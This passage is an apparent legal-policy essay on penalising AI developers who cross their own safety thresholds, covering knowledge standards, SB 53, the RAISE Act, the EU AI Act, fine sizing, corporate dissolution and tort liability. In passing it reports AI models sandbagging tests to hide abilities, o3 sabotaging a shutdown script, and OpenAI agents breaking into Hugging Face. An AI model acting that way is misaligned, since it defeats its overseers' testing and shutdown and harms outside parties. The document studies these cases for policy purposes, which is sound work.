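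The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) set the same starting sentence whether or not the danger led to harm, roughly four to five years for a first offender. A death or serious injury could justify a longer sentence.

The definition of knowledge would suit AI well because it requires near certainty of danger rather than of death. Defendants must be aware, or believe, that their conduct is "substantially certain to cause danger". Managers who think a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic can be certain that they have created that chance, though a court would still have to decide whether so small a chance is a danger.

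Under the statute, a person is responsible only for what they actually knew or believed, and prosecutors cannot attribute a colleague's knowledge to them. Prosecutors can, however, use evidence that the defendant took steps to avoid relevant information. This is a sensible compromise for a crime with a fifteen-year maximum sentence, since it protects an executive whose staff hid the facts, unless the executive told them to.

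The word "imminent" is the main obstacle to creating the same crime for AI. In *United States v. Villegas* (1991), a jury convicted the co-owner of a blood-testing laboratory under a similar provision of the Clean Water Act, over vials of blood left in a riverside bulkhead. The judge set aside the endangerment convictions because the prosecution had not proved that Villegas knew of an imminent danger. A developer whose model helps someone begin a months-long bioweapons project could likewise argue that it did not know of an imminent danger.

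Waste law also relies heavily on permits, and American AI developers do not need a permit to release a model. Hawaii's water pollution law is a broader starting point. The *Knowing endangerment* offence in the Hawaii Revised Statutes covers a breach of any rule under the relevant chapter, as well as any permit condition, although it keeps the word "imminent". An AI version could cover knowing breaches of a required safety framework and drop "imminent", but it would then need a precise threshold for which dangers are serious enough for prison.

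### Hard cases

A test result within the margin of error is usually not enough to establish knowledge. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, the result was just under the warning level and had no confidence interval, so a manager could reasonably think the true figure was almost as likely to be above that level as below it. An almost even chance is not a "high probability", so releasing a model on such a result would be reckless at most.

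A legislature can avoid this problem by changing what the developer has to know. In August 2026, OpenAI knew it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. If the law required safeguards whenever a developer could not rule out a crossing, releasing the model without them would be a knowing breach, even if its true ability remained unclear.

Suppose next that the safety team knows about a crossing but the chief executive does not. The company is still treated as knowing, under the ordinary rule that attributes employees' knowledge to it. Whether the chief executive is at fault depends on why they were not told. If a middle manager withheld the information, the chief executive may have done nothing wrong. If the chief executive expected bad results and told staff to keep them off the agenda, a jury could find wilful blindness. SB 53 makes such ignorance harder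 to maintain by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety staff and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter, although a company can test and release a model in much less time than that.

Managers cannot know the result of a test that nobody ran. Cancelling a scheduled test because an earlier version scored just below the threshold looks like wilful blindness, provided the managers thought a crossing highly probable. Never scheduling the test is harder to punish, because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate action and, under the *Model Penal Code*, failing to act is an offence only if the law makes it one or imposes a duty to act.

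A model might also hide its ability by deliberately scoring low on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that tested carefully and believed the score would have made an honest mistake of fact, which rules out knowledge. Prosecutors could not rely on what the model itself "knew", because courts count what employees know and, as Krook explains, the law treats an AI system as software or property. The position changes if staff notice warning signs, such as a model that solves hard problems for customers but fails easier ones in tests. Ignoring strong signs would be reckless and, under the Code's high-probability rule, could amount to knowledge.

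Automated testing could leave a similar gap. If AI agents run the tests and file the results, a company may hold proof that it crossed a threshold without any employee having read it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility" over some processes as it uses its model Claude to accelerate its work. A law could close this gap by treating the company as knowing a result a fixed time after it is recorded, perhaps two days.

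A developer could raise its threshold the week before a model would reach it, so that the model stays below the new one. The managers would then not have knowingly breached a threshold, even if they raised it to avoid a breach. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so the model could be on sale before the explanation appears. The timing would still be useful evidence that the managers expected the model to reach the old threshold, especially if they had told the public that it still applied. A better rule would hold each model to the framework in force when its training began.

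Companies can have reasons other than evasion for loosening a policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the company's pause commitment in February 2026 by arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is about the whole industry, but proving evasion would require evidence about a particular model.

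### Anthropic's declaration

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold requires the doubled rate of progress over a year described earlier. It also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration.

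Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold requires the company only to "observe or expect" the doubling. One day earlier, the company had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

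Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, where the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the public report understated the acceleration.

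METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The August evidence shows that Anthropic was aware of a risk that it had crossed the threshold, which on the Code's scale is well short of knowing. The evidence would show recklessness only if the risk was unjustifiable, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

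The November filing is much stronger evidence of knowledge. Anthropic chose the words itself, and investors can sue if the filing misleads them. It cannot plausibly deny that it expected the doubling by November 10. Expecting the doubling is enough to meet the threshold, so the filing comes close to proving both that Anthropic crossed it and that it knew it had.

However, the filing does not prove that the pace had already doubled, or that Anthropic knew this in August. The company has acknowledged that in the past it identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. The filing is also not an admission of wrongdoing. Under a voluntary policy, crossing the threshold calls for better security, closer monitoring and more thorough alignment assessments. Establishing a knowing breach would require proof that Anthropic had broken a legal duty attached to the threshold.

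Outsiders also cannot check the forecasts behind the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a regulator bound to secrecy could still examine them.

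### Does punishing knowledge discourage testing?

A developer that publishes an awkward result creates evidence against itself. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that fear of negligence suits could stop companies from investigating or documenting risks. The concern is greater if a penalty depends on knowledge, and the argument has four premises:

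1. The law punishes a developer more severely if it knew about the crossing.
2. Developers learn about crossings mainly through their own tests and records.
3. A developer that doesn't test therefore faces a lighter penalty than one that tests and releases anyway.
4. Developers can choose how much to test, and this difference is large enough to affect the choice.

If all four hold, developers will test less and dangerous models will reach the public unnoticed.

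A simple example shows how strong the incentive to avoid testing could be. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being above the threshold, and releasing it now is worth $200 million. The only penalty is for knowingly releasing a model above the threshold, and it is so large that no company would risk it. A developer that tests the model has a 60% chance of being able to release it, for an expected gain of $120 million. If the developer skips the test, it can release the model regardless and gain $200 million, which is $80 million more.

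There is some evidence that organisations behave like this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. But it also cites interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough safety records can reduce a company's liability. Developers also test models for reasons unrelated to the law, since they need to know what they are selling. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. The pressure against testing is likely to be strongest for tests with no commercial use, such as bioweapons trials.

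The third premise is the easiest for a legislature to change. If the law requires a specified test before release, skipping it becomes a breach in its own right. In the example, a fine above $80 million for releasing an untested model would remove the advantage of not knowing the result. The $1 million daily fine discussed earlier would be just enough, since it would reach about $90 million over three months. A duty to test works only if the rule specifies how much effort the developer must put into the test. Otherwise, a company could run a weak test and file the reassuring result.

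Outside auditors make it harder for a company to run a weak test or ignore a bad result. METR's review published the figure of 1.97, whereas Anthropic's own report had used vaguer wording. But Anthropic had invited METR and could redact what METR published. An auditor would be a better safeguard if the law guaranteed its access and let it send unredacted findings to a regulator.

Whistleblower protection helps when managers are hiding a test result. It also makes wilful blindness riskier, because an employee told to cancel a test can report the order. It helps less if nobody ever proposed the test. SB 53's protections also mainly cover staff who work on safety risks.

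Leniency for self-reporting would give developers a reason to check whether they have crossed a threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a civil penalty for companies that find violations through regular audits, report them within 21 days and correct them. The waiver excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. AI law would need a similar limit, or a developer could release a dangerous model, report itself and keep the profits. It is safest to reward reporting before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest letting a record of careful investigation count as evidence that the developer was not negligent.

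The most direct reply is to impose some liability regardless of what the developer knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks, and Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers over public harm and systemic risks. If every release above the threshold led to the same fine, developers could not escape it by avoiding the test. In the example, the fine would have to exceed $200 million if regulators caught every crossing, and $400 million if they caught half. The fine would also fall on careful developers whose models had hidden their abilities, which is hard to defend unless those who ran the required tests pay less.

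A duty to test, with a fine for skipping it, is therefore the better first step. It needs a smaller fine, and regulators can detect a missing test far more easily than a hidden ability. Heavier penalties for knowing release could then be added without making ignorance profitable. A developer that tests, finds a crossing and delays release until its safeguards are ready would face no penalty, because under a trigger threshold a bad test result is not itself a breach. Prison would still depend on what each manager knew, since the *Model Penal Code* reduces an offence without fault to a violation, which carries no prison term.

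## Penalties for crossing a threshold before anyone is harmed

Three years ago, the managers in the release case would have broken a promise but hardly any laws. A state could have argued that the promise misled customers, but no statute required the company to keep it. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaches its own safety framework has been liable for a civil penalty under California law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union can impose far larger fines under a different kind of rule. Authorities can use any of these laws before anyone is hurt.

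### How a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, the safeguards based on them, and its reviews before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The company sets each threshold itself. If it breaks its own rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

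The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking its framework. A careless developer and the managers in the release case commit the same violation, but the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity, and a judge could well treat a knowing release as more severe. SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

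The managers in the release case would have trouble hiding what they did. By the time of release, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. An honest summary would give the attorney general the evidence of a breach. If the managers leave out the test result or claim that the filters were ready, they add a second violation and perhaps a third, though the total penalty would still be at most about $3 million.

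| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeded $500 million last year | Frontier developers with the same revenue | Frontier developers with the same revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
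| What counts as a breach | Breaking one's own framework, false statements, missing reports | False statements and missing reports; probably also breaking one's own framework | Failing to implement one's framework, false statements, missing audits | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, or to co-operate with the Commission |
| Does knowledge matter? | No, but good faith can excuse a false statement | Probably as in California | Good faith can excuse a false statement | The breach must be intentional or negligent |
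| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

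New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also changed how the law decides which developers owe the heavier duties, replacing a test based on computing power with California's revenue test.

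New York probably also penalizes developers for breaching their own frameworks, since the amendment brought its law closer to California's. This is less certain, because Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists only reporting failures and false statements as grounds for suing. A developer that breached its framework and denied it could still be sued for the false statement.

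Illinois added the strongest check on compliance when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, which requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the first audits to January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Law firms differ on which duties apply in 2027. Latham & Watkins describe the law as taking effect in January 2027 with certain duties delayed, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates even the duty to publish and implement a framework to January 2028. If Crowell & Moring are right, a developer will have no Illinois framework to breach in 2027.

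In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Anyone else can complain, but no penalty follows if the attorney general declines to act. The revenue test leaves another gap. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment and no revenue last year could train a frontier model, mislead the public about its dangers and owe no penalty under SB 53.

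### Europe's different starting point

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what a company has promised, so a developer could comply fully with its own weak framework and still break European law.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, set risk tiers in it and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it another way. Breaking the code isn't automatically an offence, but it would be evidence against a signatory in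 a case about the underlying duties.

Knowledge matters slightly more in Europe than in California, because the European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer whose model had hidden its abilities from careful tests would therefore have a defence. The managers in the release case would have no such defence, and those who left the report unread would probably be negligent, which is enough for a fine.

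The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have fined any of them. Four months is a short time for such a case, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It can also demand documents without announcing it, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it is not investigating. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

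### Weakening the framework first

Suppose that on Monday the managers in the release case delete the framework's rule that filters must be ready before release. They release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework, with a justification, four weeks later. Have they broken California law?

SB 53 does not ban weakening a framework. It requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The managers published their change within the 30 days allowed. On the simplest reading, Monday's version governs Tuesday's release, so the managers face no penalty.

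The attorney general could reasonably reply that SB 53 requires compliance with a framework the company has published, so an amendment sitting in a manager's inbox arguably doesn't count yet. And if the company follows the new version while the old one stays on its website, it is giving the public a false account of how it operates. A judge might accept either argument, but no court has ruled on them.

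Both arguments fail if the company weakens its rule openly, because California penalizes a company for breaking its published rule but not for weakening it. Managers who publish the weaker rule in the morning, and honestly explain that a competitor has released a similar model, can probably release theirs lawfully that afternoon.

Some frameworks provide for this. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

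Astra's release shows that a company can be rewriting its framework around the time a model crosses one of its thresholds. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and it released the model within days. A rewrite can tighten or loosen a framework, and OpenAI described its work that August as strengthening its safeguards. An attorney general investigating the release would still have to establish which version applied on which day.

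European law makes it less useful for a company to loosen its own thresholds. Signatories to the code must keep their frameworks at least state of the art, record how and why they changed them, and give the Commission each update within five business days. The duty to reduce systemic risk also applies whatever the new framework contains. American legislators could get some of the same effect by requiring a waiting period, such as 90 days, between publishing a looser threshold and using it. A company with a finished model would then have to delay its release to benefit from the change, and would lose the head start it wanted.

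### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as its first to reach the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework attached to that threshold. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or concealing its abilities.

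OpenAI denied any breach. It acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous, but argued that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. It had found no such autonomy in its tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

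Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The complaint seems to me, on balance, to expose a defect in the law more than to establish a violation.

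A judge would have to interpret a rule that the defendant wrote for itself. A company framework with fines attached resembles both a contract and a penal law, so lawyers could argue for opposite approaches. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they read an unclear penal law in favour of the accused.

A strict reading could also penalize caution. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but it treated the model as High anyway. That choice made the disputed safeguards apply. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case, so a fine might lead other developers to classify their models later. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the episode as part of a wider pattern in which companies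 put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict.

In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no SB 53 case over the model since. In July, experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for models it used internally. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of that incident in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

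The lawsuit followed in November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, on unfair competition and public nuisance, although one of its many allegations, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, sounds like an SB 53 violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

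The definitions in SB 53 may help explain the choice. A loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's computers and injure nobody may meet neither condition. The unfair competition law has no such limits. Its penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but courts can find a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

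OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants it to be stricter. In August it asked California to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but acknowledged that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Such requirements would let California enforce more than the commitments a company writes for itself.

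### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will cross a threshold if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. To deter that company, the fine must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of being caught:

*F* > *G* / *p*

If the head start in the release case is worth $500 million and regulators have a 50% chance of catching the breach, the fine must exceed $1 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.5).

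| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it offsets if *p* is 1 in 2 | What it would take to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $500,000 | 1,000 violations |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $500,000 for a first violation | 334 violations |
| New York before the amendment | $10 million, then $30 million | $5 million for a first violation | 34 violations |
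| FRONTIER Act (a bill), one violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | $45 million | 1,000 days |
| EU, for a company with a turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million | One fine |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion the example requires. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could try to count each day or each missing safeguard separately. Counting by the day for three months would produce about $90 million, less than a tenth of the required amount. Only the European fine, at up to 3% of turnover, can reach $1 billion, and only for a developer with a turnover of at least $33 billion. A developer with a turnover of $2 billion would risk no more than $60 million.

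The chance of paying a fine is also lower than the chance of being noticed. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex was public, and nobody has paid a fine for it. To collect a fine, the authorities must notice the problem, decide to sue and then win. If the chances of those steps are 90%, 50% and 60%, the chance of paying is only 27%, and the fine has to exceed $1.85 billion to deter the company. Delay weakens the deterrent further. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion fine paid after three years costs the company about $750 million in today's money.

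A court can deter a company with a smaller fine if it also takes away the company's gain, which lawyers call disgorgement. The company then loses *F* + *G* if caught, so the fine only has to exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, that means more than $500 million instead of more than $1 billion. California is asking for disgorgement in its case against OpenAI. But it is hard to prove how much of a company's profit came from releasing a model three months early.

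Many economists would base the fine on the expected harm instead of the gain, following Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. The early release described at the start carried an expected harm of $1 billion, which at even odds of detection implies a fine of $2 billion. A company with $3 billion to gain would pay that and release the model. That outcome is reasonable for ordinary pollution, where some activities are worth the damage they cause, but it defeats the purpose of a prohibition threshold. For those thresholds, the fine should be based on the gain or the expected harm, whichever is larger.

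Real companies also care about things other than fines. OpenAI delayed work on Astra and said its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", when California could have fined it $1 million for a breach. Customers, investors, staff and the fear of new laws evidently had some influence. But OpenAI was then under investigation for a hack that had made news around the world. The fine matters most for a company whose breach is still secret, because it faces much less of that pressure.

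Even if a fine is the right size, the company pays it, while the managers who chose to release the model may keep their bonuses and shares. A fine that large could also bankrupt the developer or exceed legal limits on punishment. Some legislators would therefore rather threaten the managers with prison and the company with dissolution.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and have a new federal agency monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a person who violated or tried to evade these rules would face up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the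 "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that dissolves it, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

Press reports differ on whether Sanders had introduced the bill on the day he announced it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had, but Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*, wrote that he planned to. Gizmodo considered the bill very unlikely to pass under the current administration.

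Sanders argues for the ban by citing AI executives' acknowledgment that they may not be able to control their own technology. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the announcement came on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a system escaped all human control, no later fine or lawsuit would repair the damage, so the sponsors want penalties severe enough to deter anyone from trying to build one. The penalties must cover attempts because no one may be left to bring a prosecution after the threshold is crossed.

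The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair, though it makes existing law look slightly more lenient than it is. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme carries up to 20 years, but unlawfully producing an atomic weapon in the United States carries at least 25. The analogy is weaker on proof, because inspectors can identify enriched uranium with instruments and no comparable test exists for superintelligence.

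That makes the definition the bill's most serious problem. One of its markers is a system's ability to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, and nobody considered o3 superintelligent. By itself, that marker could cover models that are already obsolete. If prosecutors also had to prove that a system was vastly more capable than humans, engineers might not know whether they were breaking the law until they had built the system. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow, and they would closely scrutinize one with a 20-year sentence. Defining the threshold with a named test and a fixed score, like those discussed earlier for cyberattacks, would help.

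Prison and dissolution also affect employees differently. A prosecutor seeking prison normally has to prove each defendant's own guilt, which protects an engineer who worked on drug discovery and never heard about the forbidden project. That engineer would still lose their job if the company were dissolved. The threat of dissolution gives thousands of employees a reason to report a dangerous project before it crosses the line, but also a reason to keep quiet once it has.

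Developers might also leave the country. The bill therefore directs the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. A company that wants American customers would gain little by moving if it couldn't sell to them. But one that wanted superintelligence for its own research or trading wouldn't need customers, and a foreign government might welcome it. Relocation is therefore a greater risk with these projects, which the bill's sponsors should fear most, than with ordinary commercial developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects the premise, arguing that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely and let everyone direct it.

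### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is the best-known American example of a company ended by a prosecution. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, and its staff shredded large numbers of documents as regulators began to investigate Enron in the autumn of 2001. Prosecutors indicted the firm itself for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The fine was $500,000, but by the end of August Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

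In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Andersen might have been guilty under proper instructions, but by then there was no business left to retry or restore. An AI case would probably also depend on whether the company knew it was doing wrong, and an appeal could take just as long. If Congress adopts a corporate death penalty, the penalty should take effect only after the last appeal, and a separate order should keep the model switched off until then.

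Arthur Andersen's collapse is a poor guide to how easily prosecution destroys a company, however, because an auditor depends on its reputation and Andersen's clients had begun to leave before the indictment. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff (2013) examined convictions of publicly traded American companies between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. An AI developer sells access to a model that customers have built into their own products, so it might survive an indictment that would destroy an accounting firm. If so, ordinary prosecution would be less drastic than its critics fear, and dissolving the developer would require a court order.

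Andersen's collapse also left its expertise intact. Partners and whole teams moved to the four remaining large firms and took many of their clients with them. If a court dissolved an AI developer, its researchers could likewise join competitors, and creditors would want to sell its chips and models. Under Sanders's bill, the agency would supervise the destruction of the most dangerous model. But the researchers would still know how to build another one, and after a dissolution they would probably work for a company with one fewer competitor.

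## Liability for catastrophic harm

Suppose that three months after the early release, a customer uses the model to make a pathogen and 400 people die. Every fine described so far goes to a government, so to get compensation the families have to sue under tort law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongly harmed them. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

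### What the families must prove

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and damage. The developer must have owed the victims reasonable care and failed to take it, and the failure must have caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

Everyone owes a general duty not to injure people or damage property carelessly, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, so a developer owes it even to strangers who never used its model. But the duty rarely protects people who lose only money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Much of the damage from a pandemic or a long power cut would also be purely financial, so a developer might be liable for far less than the total harm.

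The published threshold helps the families most in proving that the developer breached its duty of care. Without one, jurors would hear opposing experts argue about what a careful developer would have done. In the release case, the developer had already written down which safeguards the danger required, and it released the model without them.

The families could also rely on SB 53. California courts presume a defendant was negligent if it harmed someone by breaking a statute meant to protect such people from that kind of harm. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law that only the attorney general can enforce. The families could answer that the legislature's findings link public safety to developers "taking due care". No court has decided whether the presumption applies to violations of SB 53.

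If the presumption fails, the jury can still treat the company's breach of its own framework as evidence of carelessness. Courts usually don't make a company's own rule the legal standard, because a company with strict rules would then be easier to sue than one with none. Following a weak framework isn't a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats didn't have one.

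Causation is harder. The families must show that the deaths would probably not have happened if the developer had waited for its safeguards. Suppose the attacker had a 10% chance of success without the model and a 15% chance with it. If the attack succeeded, the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three (5 ÷ 15). In general, if the model multiplies the chance of success by *k*, the probability that it made the difference is

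(*k* − 1) / *k*

The probability that the attack would have failed without the model exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chances of success. Many American courts use the same doubling rule in cases about toxic chemicals. A factor of 1.97, as in Anthropic's bioweapons trial, would give 49%, although that trial measured test scores, not successful attacks. Chat logs might provide better evidence, for example if the model solved a problem that had stopped the attacker for months. The developer could still escape liability by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same help.

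The developer would also blame the criminal. A third party's crime can break the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but usually only if the crime was unforeseeable. A company whose framework describes this very crime would find it hard to argue that, though some courts might still accept the argument. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts in different states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and expect similar disagreement over AI.

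### Punitive damages for conscious disregard

Compensation depends on the victims' losses, however careless the developer was. Courts can also award punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes the defendant, for reckless indifference to other people's safety. The standard example is a defendant who knew of a substantial risk and went ahead.

To win punitive damages in California, the families would need clear and convincing evidence of "conscious disregard", a higher standard than for ordinary negligence. They would also have to show that the disregard involved an officer, director or managing agent, meaning someone senior enough to shape company policy. The testing team's written report would probably satisfy both requirements if such a person had read it. If it had gone no higher than a junior product manager, the company would still owe compensation but might avoid punitive damages.

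### The case for strict liability

If the managers in the release case had been careful and the model had hidden its abilities from good tests, the families would probably lose a negligence suit. Under strict liability they could win, because the developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. The choice between the two rules therefore matters more for honest mistakes than for knowing crossings, where carelessness is easy to prove.

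Supporters of strict liability argue that developers should pay for the harm their AI causes even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI with driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, checking whether they took standard precautions but not whether they should have released the model. Strict liability would make developers consider that question themselves, because they would pay for any resulting harm.

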